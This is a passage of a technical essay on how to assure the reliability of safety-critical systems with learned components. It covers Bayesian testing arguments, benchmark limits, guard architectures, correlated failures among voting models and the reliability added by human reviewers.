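Airliners enter service without three billion hours of testing because engineers also examine how the aircraft are designed and built. Rushby uses Littlewood's idea of a "probability of perfection" to explain how such examination can support a claim about failure rates. Perfect software never fails, so the chance that software fails on a given demand cannot exceed the chance that it is imperfect. An assessor with good reason to think that a program is very probably free of faults can therefore put an upper bound on its chance of failure.

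Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior, but they may be able to justify a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from such a statement. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, CBI takes, from all the priors that fit the statement, the one that gives the least favourable answer.

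Suppose the claim is again a failure probability below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, and the assessor is already 80% confident that it is below 10⁻⁴. In the least favourable case, the 80% is all at 10⁻⁴ and the other 20% is just above 10⁻³, where a system that doesn't meet the claim is most likely to pass every test. About 1,730 tests without a failure then raise the confidence to 95%, compared with 2,995 without the prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 90% needs about 830. These reductions are useful, but far too small to make it practical to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing.

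Confidence that there are no faults gives a much larger gain. Bloomfield and Rushby say that with such confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. If an assessor is 95% confident that the software has no faults, and assumes the worst if it does have them, then after n hours without a failure the chance of another 10n is at least 96%. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would put it at 9%. However, the assessor could have put the chance of 10n hours without a failure at 95% or more before running any tests. The tests add about one percentage point, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the reasons for the original 95%.

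### Starting with a small fleet

Bootstrapping further reduces the testing needed at the start, because the first prediction covers only a short period of operation. An aircraft type may need to fly safely for 10⁹ hours in all, but the few aircraft in service in its first year will fly perhaps 10⁵ hours in total. With the tenfold gain from CBI, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough for a prediction about that year. If the year passes without a failure, its 10⁵ hours support a prediction for the next 10⁶, and five such steps, counting the first, reach 10⁹. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same procedure in steps of six months, with about 1,000 test flights before certification.

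According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design. He also objects that it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher in the early years. Consistent with their use of ALARP over time, they consider this ethically sound because the assurance is adequate at every stage.

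The 96% chance of a clean first year given above leaves up to a 4% chance of a failure somewhere in 10⁵ flight hours. The expected number of accidents is small because so few aircraft are flying. But each passenger is assured only that the failure rate is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 400 times the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ for one failure condition. The true risk may be far lower, but nobody can yet show that. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is convincing if the early risk would be tolerable for the people who bear it, and a small total number of accidents does not establish that.

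Bootstrapping also needs a plan for the first failure. Airlines must report incidents, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

### What machine learning changes

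Machine learning removes the most valuable part of this argument, the confidence that a design has no faults. Engineers cannot gain that confidence by inspecting a neural network, and the failures of AI systems in operation are evidence against it. An assessor can still start from a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence in some failure rate, but needs evidence for it. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from testing, which must meet several conditions to count as evidence.

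The first condition is that the tests resemble real use. Rushby calls random testing statistically valid only if each kind of case is as likely in the test as in operation. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile, and they can differ between users of the same software. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would fail about 13% of the time for a user who drew nine-tenths of their questions from the first set and the rest from the second, and about 41% of the time for a user with the opposite mix.

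A model may answer the same question differently when the wording or layout changes, so tests must match more than the topics users ask about. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of the prompts given to LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model from Meta, and saw its accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points. That result doesn't measure how often users' prompts have a bad format, so testers also have to find out how people phrase their requests.

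Someone must also know the correct answer to each test. If the checker misses half of all failures, a clean run of 3,000 tests is only as strong as a clean run of 1,500 with a perfect checker. If it wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 correct answers, a flawless model will appear to fail about three times in the same run. The checker's false-alarm rate must therefore be much lower than the failure rate under test. People disagree about many answers, and a language model used as a judge can favour longer answers or its own. Logs that do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with CBI, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

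The tests must be independent too. Suppose 3,000 answers come from 300 conversations of ten answers each, and an early misunderstanding spoils a whole conversation. In the extreme case, where all ten answers succeed or fail together, the testers have only 300 independent tests. If they saw no failures, they could then support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1%, not 0.1%.

Finally, future conditions have to resemble past ones. If customers start asking about a new product, or a hospital buys a different scanner, the old tests no longer represent current use. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must rule out effects that build up over time inside the software.

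### Why a benchmark score is different

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, were not built to meet these conditions. Zhao compares challenging benchmarks to debug testing, in which testers look for failures so that developers can remove their causes. Debug testers rightly choose difficult and unusual cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often failures will occur in use, so it needs ordinary cases in their ordinary proportions.

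Removing many faults can prevent fewer failures than removing one. Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A tester who counted bugs would prefer the first result, but a user would prefer the second because it prevents ten times as many failures. Similarly, a model can improve on hard benchmark questions but still make a common mistake in routine work. A low score on hard questions can also make a model look worse than it would be in use.

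Even a perfect test score would prove little about rare failures. If a model answers all 500 questions of a benchmark correctly, the result shows only that its failure probability is below about 0.6%, and only if the questions represent its actual work. Testers can sometimes sample difficult cases more often than they occur in practice, then give each one less weight to compensate. This requires knowing how often those cases occur, and weighting cannot replace cases that nobody tested.

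Zhao proposes that developers state an operational claim instead of relying on a score. In an invented example, a company will accept a customer-service model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. The estimated failure rate from testing is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model yet. Zhao presents this as a research agenda and has not validated the whole method.

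### When the model changes

All the evidence so far concerns one version of a system. Developers often retrain or replace models, and a user of an online service may have no say in when this happens. Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, and nobody can tell from the new parameters which behaviour stayed the same. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the periods between significant updates, which include further training and changes to the decision threshold. A service that can check 1,000 real cases a day needs 30 days to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁴, so a monthly update would make the evidence out of date as soon as there was enough of it.

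Discarding a system's whole operating record when conditions change may be too strict. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to keep part of it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻³ from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

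This method assumes the car's software stays the same, and Salako and Muhammad leave updates to future work. They mention related studies from 2022 and 2024 that reuse evidence after the vehicle itself changes, including one that assumes the change is an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for a retrained model. Weather records can support the belief that summer is safer, but a higher average score is weak evidence that a new model has fewer rare failures. Testing directly whether it has fewer would take about as many cases as testing the new model from scratch.

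*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that when a model has changed materially, developers can often keep an evaluation's task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedure, but need new evidence about the model's outputs. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) examined 714 public machine-learning pipelines, the chains of steps that turn data into a model. It concludes that reusing an earlier result is safe only if developers have declared everything the result depends on, and that software can find most of the missing declarations with little effort. Knowing these dependencies helps developers decide which checks to repeat, but it does not give them a failure rate for the new model.

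For some systems, the practical answer is to repeat the tests. A hospital that has collected 30,000 representative scans with verified diagnoses can quickly run a new model on all of them. It must keep the scans away from the developers, because a model tuned to those cases may do worse on new patients, and it must add recent scans as its equipment and patients change. However, stored scans test only the model. If a radiologist's reading depends on what the model displays, the hospital needs new readings by radiologists to learn how they perform with the model.

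## Improving the learned component or guarding it

Designers who cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough can either improve it until the evidence is sufficient or design the rest of the system so that the component's errors rarely cause harm. Most systems need some of both, but engineers disagree about which the safety argument should mainly rely on.

### From 97% to one in a billion

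The National Academies report that the best computer vision algorithm is 97.0% correct on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone.

The comparison makes the algorithm look better than it should. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, the Academies' source for the 97.0%, report it as top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right for only 84.3% of the photographs. A car has to act on one interpretation of a scene, so the more relevant error rate is 15.7%, about five times the 3% in the comparison. But neither percentage shows the best that machine learning can do, because the result is old and Tan and Le left out of their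 table any model that combined several networks or had trained on billions of extra images.

The 10⁻⁹ has a different problem, which is that the Academies give it no unit. In aviation it is a limit on failures per flight hour, whereas ImageNet accuracy is a share of images. Converting one into the other takes two more numbers:

failures per hour = images per hour × errors per image × share of errors that cause a failure

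A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate would mean 1,080 errors an hour. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, only about one error in a trillion could cause a failure. The gap between the error rate and the limit is certainly huge, but its size cannot be calculated from these two figures, because nobody knows what share of the errors on a photograph benchmark would cause a failure. One wrong image among many right ones usually does no harm, and confusing two breeds of dog never matters for driving, but a persistent error about one pedestrian may kill.

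### Four qualities of a better component

The Academies want researchers to improve four qualities of learned components. Uncertainty quantification is the ability to estimate how uncertain the answer to each input is. Low uncertainty should guarantee high accuracy, and high uncertainty should trigger some other protection. Competence modelling is the ability to detect inputs outside what the component has learned, such as an X-ray that shows a new disease. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate under a known range of disturbances, such as sensor noise. Traceability lets engineers trace an error to the training data that caused it or to a violation of the operating conditions.

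Traceability mainly helps developers prevent another failure after one has occurred. It is also the hardest of the four to achieve in foundation models, the very large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The Academies say the scale of these models and their training data has so far made tracing virtually impossible.

Robustness matters because a tiny change to an image can change a network's answer completely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe alterations that no human would notice, and small stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. Researchers can guarantee robustness for relatively simple networks, but not yet for a self-driving car's object detector. Robustness also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a robust network could keep labeling a pedestrian as a post however the light changes.

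A learned component's training examples serve as its specification, so the Academies want developers to state, before training, how much data the component needs and how it must vary. A pedestrian detector might need examples of people of every height, at night and in rain, pushing prams and carrying umbrellas. The Academies also want developers to test whether the network has learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognising pedestrians by the pavement they usually stand on.

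### Letting the model decline to answer

If a model's uncertainty estimates are good, designers can use abstention, where the model doesn't answer when its confidence is low and the case goes to a person or a fallback instead. Suppose a model gets 30,000 of a million inputs wrong, and the 100,000 inputs on which it is least confident include 95% of those errors. If it abstains on those 100,000, it makes 1,500 errors on the other 900,000, or one in 600. Abstention has then cut the error rate on the cases the model answers 18-fold without any change to the model itself.

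The other 100,000 cases still need an answer, and the model would have got 71,500 of them right. If the fallback gets 5% of them wrong, it adds 5,000 errors, for a total of 6,500 in a million. That is much better than 30,000, but most of the remaining errors come from the fallback. A hospital can hold a scan until somebody looks at it, but a car at speed can't wait, so its fallback has to be a mechanism that can act within a second or so.

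Abstention also leaves the error rate far above what safety-critical systems require. For the model to make at most one error in its 900,000 answers, the 100,000 inputs it declines to answer would have to include at least 29,999 of the 30,000 it would get wrong.

Good abstention requires confidence figures that separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibrated figures may not do this. When a calibrated model reports 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time. A model that reported 97% confidence for every input and was wrong on 3% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its designers could not use those figures to choose which inputs to set aside.

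### Inputs unlike the training data

A model's confidence is least useful when an input is unlike anything in the training data. An image classifier typically computes a score for each category it has learned and converts the scores into confidence percentages that add up to 100. These percentages compare the learned categories and do not measure whether the image resembles the training data. A scan that shows a new disease may therefore get 99% for "healthy" because it looks even less like the diseases the classifier has learned.

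Even a few such inputs can undo much of the benefit of abstention. Suppose 10,000 of the next million inputs are of a new kind, and the model is confident about all of them but wrong about half. They add 5,000 errors to the roughly 1,500 from familiar inputs. The error rate among the model's answers rises from 0.17% to 0.72%, and the increase doesn't show in its confidence figures.

Even a small change in conditions can make a learned component perform much worse. The National Academies describe racing drones with a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed the drones.

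Developers can add a separate detector that flags inputs far from the training data. But the National Academies warn that such detectors depend on the training data already varying in every important way that new inputs will, and that nobody can check this before deployment. If all the training scans come from one manufacturer's machines, for example, the detector may have learned to ignore the features that distinguish another manufacturer's scans. Developers can test the detector only on the kinds of new input they have thought of, which they could have included in the training data.

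The Academies' answer is an "outer loop", in which the system detects a novelty in operation, people work out what it is, and developers collect data and retrain. This helps with later cases of the same kind, provided the first was noticed and survivable. Each retraining also produces a new model, which needs new test evidence.

### How a guard works

To design a guard, Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system such as a self-driving car into perception and action. The perception system interprets sensor data and builds a local model, a record of the road layout and where everything is. The action system uses the local model to decide what to do. The guard checks each proposed action against a local model and rules about how objects move.

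A simple example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A neural network may fly the drone, but ordinary navigation and guidance systems can determine its position and turn it back at the boundary. These systems act as the guard and do not need to recognise anything, so engineers can build and check them by traditional methods.

Such a guard supports an unusually strong argument. Suppose engineers can justify 99% confidence that the boundary program has no faults, and that the network tries to leave the airspace once in 1,000 hours. An escape requires both an attempt and a faulty guard. Even if a faulty guard never worked at all, the expected rate would be at most 10⁻³ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ escapes per hour. Multiplying is legitimate here because the network's behaviour has no effect on whether the boundary program contains a fault. (Hardware breakdowns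 need a separate estimate.)

A car on a public road needs more layers. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's designs, two different learned perception systems contribute to one local model. A learned action system makes plans from that model, and a conventional program, the action guard, checks them. A backup guard with its own simple sensor can override everything else. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of a cardboard box on the road, which can be adapted to this design. The car is travelling at 70 miles per hour.

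1. The sensors register an object ahead. One perception system classifies it as an empty box and the other as an unidentified obstruction.
2. The local model records an object of uncertain type in the car's lane.
3. The action system treats the object as a box and plans to drive over it.
4. The action guard calculates that the planned path meets a possible obstruction, and rejects the plan. If the next lane is clear, the car moves over and continues.
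5. If both perception systems had dismissed the object, the action guard would have approved the plan. The backup guard does not use the local model. Its radar detects something solid ahead, and it applies the brakes. Slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car stops in about 70 metres.

The claim that the car will not hit the object depends only on the backup guard. The other layers have to make the guard's interventions rare, because sudden braking on a motorway is unpleasant and may cause a rear-end collision. Nuclear power stations use similar layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it goes on producing power, and a separate shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. The limitation system spares the operator many expensive shutdowns, although the final safety claim does not rely on it.

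Layers can also interfere with each other. A planned manoeuvre may be safe but likely to trigger the emergency brakes, so the action system has to choose a worse one. A simple backup also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

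Designers can make a guard's task easier by narrowing the conditions it works in. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest assuring emergency braking for a narrow case, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Other guards would cover other situations, and a selector would switch between them. The selector would probably need machine learning, but it would only have to recognise a few broad situations. Designers can also narrow the conditions for the whole system. A driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track does not need to recognise cyclists, but it can only run where there is a track.

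### When the guard has to perceive the world

Many guards need more information than a position reading or a radar echo provides. A guard that checks whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian stepping off the kerb has to detect the pedestrian, and the only practical way to do that may be with another neural network. The safety argument then depends on the same kind of component that the guard was supposed to make safe.

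Suppose a learned driving system proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours. Half of these actions come from bad planning with a correct local model, and half come from a local model that omits a person or vehicle. Suppose also that the guard overlooks 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions when the local model is correct.

| Protection | Dangerous actions per hour that get through |
|---|---|
| No guard | 10⁻³ |
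| Guard with an assured view of everything relevant | 10⁻⁷ |
| Guard that uses the learned local model | about 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Guard with its own learned perception | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A guard that relies on the car's own local model stops nearly all the bad plans, but it cannot block a plan that would hit a pedestrian missing from that model. It therefore only halves the danger, however carefully engineers have verified its program. The last row assumes that the guard's separate perception system misses 1 in 20 of the people and vehicles that the first system missed. The result is 20 times better than with a shared model and 250 times worse than with an assured view. The 1 in 20 is also difficult to establish, because testers would need a large collection of objects that the first system had missed, and these may be unusually hard for any system to recognise.

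The National Academies suggest additional sensors as one safeguard, because radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can work well when camera-based recognition fails. But software has to combine the sensors' data. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the radar registered her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The lidar then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else and unknown at different times. The software kept changing which sensor it gave priority to, so it never determined where she was heading. Developers now have better methods of combining sensor data, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure them.

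For the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend perception that starts from the local model and predicts the next sensor readings. A large prediction error triggers a slower and more thorough analysis. For instance, if a vehicle that the system has been tracking disappears, the analysis may indicate that a white lorry, invisible against the clouds, has come between them. The car can then slow down for a lorry that its cameras have not detected. The continuous check against predictions is attractive, but the design still contains learned parts, and Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in it.

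General knowledge can also correct perception, with some risk. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system that rejects a report of a bicycle on a freeway because bicycles are not allowed there and the network has probably detected a picture on the back of a truck. Rejecting the report would usually be right, but a guard that applied the rule strictly would ignore the rare cyclist who strayed onto the road.

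### Outputs that software can check

Guards are much easier to build when the component produces something that conventional software can verify. If a language model writes a program and a verification tool proves that the program meets its specification, it does not matter how the model wrote it. The same applies to a timetable or a mechanical design that engineers can test in a trusted simulator. When a check fails, the tool can often produce a counterexample (a case in which the proposal goes wrong) that the model can use in another attempt.

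The guarantee covers only what the tool checks, so it does not extend to hazards that the specification omits. Some designs are also too original for the tools to check. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an aeroplane with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator might not handle. There may be no reliable tool for checking a business strategy or a diagnosis.

Partial checks are possible for some decisions about people. A lender could run a loan application again with a different race or gender and compare the results. It could also require the model to output what would have changed the decision, such as an income $5,000 higher, and reject any decision whose explanation conflicts with the lending policy. However, these explanations can be misleading, and passing both checks does not show that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

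### How much redundancy helps

Where no simple check exists, designers often run several learned components and take a majority vote. Suppose five models each get 5% of inputs wrong, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

A vote among five mediocre models fails on about 0.12% of inputs, so it seems to do better than one model with a 1% error rate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), by Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the AI company Lyzr, builds on this calculation and claims that up to 13 voters, drawn from different model families, can reduce the error rate to 3.4 per million.

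The calculation is correct if the models' errors are independent. Suppose instead that each model still gets 5% of inputs wrong, but 1% of inputs are so difficult or misleading that they defeat all five models, and only the remaining errors are independent. The vote then fails on about 1.06% of inputs, nine times as many as before. More voters would remove the 0.06%, but even a thousand could not bring the rate below 1%. Reliability engineers call such shared failures common-cause failures.

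Patel and colleagues offer a formula for such cases. It treats the voters as failing together in a fraction ρ of cases, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, and gives a limit of

(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independence) + ρ × (error rate of one voter)

The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With a 5% error rate for each voter, the formula's second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The formula gives an upper limit, so the true rate could be lower, but the formula cannot support a claim of 3.4 per million. The paper also states that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. At that correlation the formula gives almost 5%, so 11 voters would be hardly better than one.

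### Evidence that machines fail together

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the results. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked without communicating, each writing a program from the same specification to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly geometric ones.

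Programs can fail together even when their programmers did not copy from one another, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while each program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Eckhardt and Lee gave a general theory of this effect around the time of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

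Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote the interceptor program once. Forty-eight programs passed a first screen of 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

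Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different tools and in different languages, so a design team could have chosen three seemingly diverse programs and still had the same fault in all of them.

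Voting was still worthwhile. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting gives good protection against one unusually bad program, but little against a mistake that most programs share. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs, but correlation reduced a possible thousandfold improvement to a threefold one. The experiment covers one specification, and a different problem might give a better or worse result.

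An earlier survey, *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), also reports that diversity improves fault tolerance despite shared failures, and that the benefit decreases over time. Designers cannot judge the benefit by comparing the programs' code, since two very different programs can result from the same misunderstanding. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore treats differences in how programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs.

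Errors are even more strongly correlated among language models that answer questions directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not be used to identify which model that was. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This is the worst case for voting, because different wrong answers would have split the vote against the right one.

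Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. Averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it as much as averaging about 2.1 independent forecasters.

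Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Some of the agreement had an obvious cause, such as one model being based on another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer who chooses two suppliers for diversity therefore cannot tell from their names how diverse their models are.

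Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they doubt that anyone can show how much more reliable a particular system is. If two components each fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, multiplying the rates gives 1 in 100 million, but confirming that figure directly would take about 300 million tests of the pair. Designers can reasonably claim a modest benefit and use diversity to reduce the demands on an assured backup. They should also prefer components that work in different ways, such as a camera and a radar, to several networks that interpret the same images.

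### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that developers should engineer systems that use AI safely instead of trying to make AI models safe. They believe that a large language model has huge numbers of defects, each of which rarely appears, so further training removes some and leaves many more. They also argue that the same model can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a pharmacy, so engineers can list the hazards and set a failure rate only when they know the application. A guard for that application may be simple enough for people to understand completely. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulators to assess deployed systems, and to require or reward external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

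The case for assuring the model itself is strongest where guards work least well. A guard that needs machine learning to recognise a pedestrian must itself be assured, which is impossible if assurance for learned components is ruled out. General-purpose assistants are even harder to guard, because a guard that could tell good medical advice from bad would need much of the assistant's own medical knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such systems will probably involve more AI. Guards also protect only against anticipated hazards, whereas a component that perceives and decides well may cope with some unanticipated ones. The National Academies lean towards this view in one finding, where they call for redesigned components that maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions.

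To improve the learned component, some groups that work on autonomous systems list hazards and assemble training data to cover each one. This makes training more systematic, but no measure of coverage yet gives a failure rate. Formal verification goes further, because a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester would try. It works for networks with few inputs. It is difficult for camera images, partly because of their size and partly because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Without that definition, a proof can establish that similar images get the same label, but not that the label is right.

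Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, offers the largest gain if it succeeds, because a full explanation of why a network works could give engineers the kind of confidence in its design that they already have in airliner software. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that this work was still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

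Much of the disagreement disappears once the application is specified. If a simple program can check the safety property, as it can for a drone's position, guarding the component gives a stronger safety argument than any available method of improving it. If the check is about as difficult as the task, the guard must itself be a learned component, and the quality of both matters. For the strictest reliability requirements, Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument, because no method for assuring a large network yet supports a claim of a failure rate anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

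A better component still makes a guard's task easier. Suppose a system may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours, a rate far too low to verify by direct testing. If its guard misses at most 1 dangerous action in 10,000, the component can propose up to one every 1,000 hours. It is feasible to test both figures at 95% confidence, with about 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal for the component and about 30,000 successful tests for the guard. But the two figures can be multiplied only if the guard performs as well on the component's real errors as it did in its tests, so the testers have to collect situations in which the component failed and test the guard on them.

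## How much reliability a human reviewer adds

A person who checks a learned component's output is another kind of guard, and adds more reliability when the two rarely miss the same thing. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives an optimistic calculation, which assumes that a laboratory researcher and an AI assistant miss hazards independently. If the researcher notices 80% of hazards and the assistant notices 60%, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The assistant is much worse than the researcher at noticing hazards, but adding it still reduces the share missed from 20% to 8%.

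Radpour uses this arithmetic to criticize a benchmark whose developers judged models unsafe for laboratories because they did not exceed 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. The criticism is fair in one respect, since a model's score alone cannot show how much safer it would make a laboratory. But the 8% was calculated by multiplication, not measured. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous errors occur when people defer to a wrong output, but expects a purely advisory tool's errors to be largely unrelated to people's lapses of attention. Experiments with real reviewers give reasons to doubt this expectation.

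### Hard cases are often hard for both

Suppose that half of the hazards are easy to notice and half are hard, and that the person acts on everything the tool flags. These invented figures keep the same averages as Radpour's example:

| | Easy half | Hard half | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone misses | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Tool alone misses | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both miss, if the tool does not affect the person | 0% | 24% | 12% |
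| Both miss, if the tool's silence raises the person's misses on hard cases to 70% | 0% | 42% | 21% |

In the third row, the pair misses 12% of hazards, compared with the 8% it would miss if their errors were independent. In the last row, the person does worse with the tool than without it, because they pay less attention to hard hazards that the tool has not flagged. If the person misses more than two in three of those hazards, the laboratory would be safer without the tool.

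Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula for a person and a tool that examine the same case separately:

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(tool misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the cases that are difficult for the person also tend to be difficult for the tool. In the third row it is 4 percentage points, the difference between 12% and 8%. It can also be negative, as with a tool that misses 60% of the easy hazards and 20% of the hard ones. This tool has the same average accuracy as the one in the third row, but the person and tool together miss only 4% of hazards. A buyer who compares tools by average accuracy would see no difference between these two tools, although the person misses three times as many hazards when working with the first as with the second.

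The same formula applies to two people. If half the hazards are hard, and each person misses 40% of those and none of the easy ones, together they miss 8% of all hazards. That is twice the 4% you would get by multiplying their average miss rates.

All these figures leave out false alarms. If the person wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and the tool 20%, and their false alarms are independent, a laboratory that investigates every flag will investigate 24% of its harmless cases. Radpour treats false alarms as an inconvenience and missed hazards as catastrophic, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that without a limit on false alarms, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything. Frequent false alarms also change how people interpret a tool's flags, as happened with software for reading breast X-rays.

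### When the tool changes the person's judgement

That software marks areas of a mammogram, a breast X-ray, that might show cancer. Its designers meant the reader to study the film first and then look at the marks. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers always did so, and proposed a second formula for people who may be influenced by what the tool shows:

P(person misses) = P(misses if tool is right) × P(tool is right) + P(misses if tool is wrong) × P(tool is wrong)

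A worked example uses hypothetical numbers of a realistic size and covers only women who have cancer. In it, 90% of the cancers are easy to detect. The tool fails to mark 7% of these, and the reader misses 14% of the marked ones and 18% of the unmarked ones. The other 10% are difficult. The tool fails to mark 41% of these, and the reader misses 40% of the marked ones and 90% of the unmarked ones. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers.

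Cutting the tool's failures on easy cancers tenfold reduces the reader's miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are far rarer, reduces it to 17.1%. Even with a tool that never failed, the rate would be 16.6%, because readers also misjudge cancers that the tool has marked. Developers therefore gain most by improving a tool on the cases where its failures most affect people's decisions.

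The gap between 40% and 90% does not prove that the tool misled anyone, because some of the "difficult" cancers may be nearly invisible, so that reader and tool both miss them. Telling the two explanations apart requires having readers examine the same films without the tool.

### An experiment on automation bias

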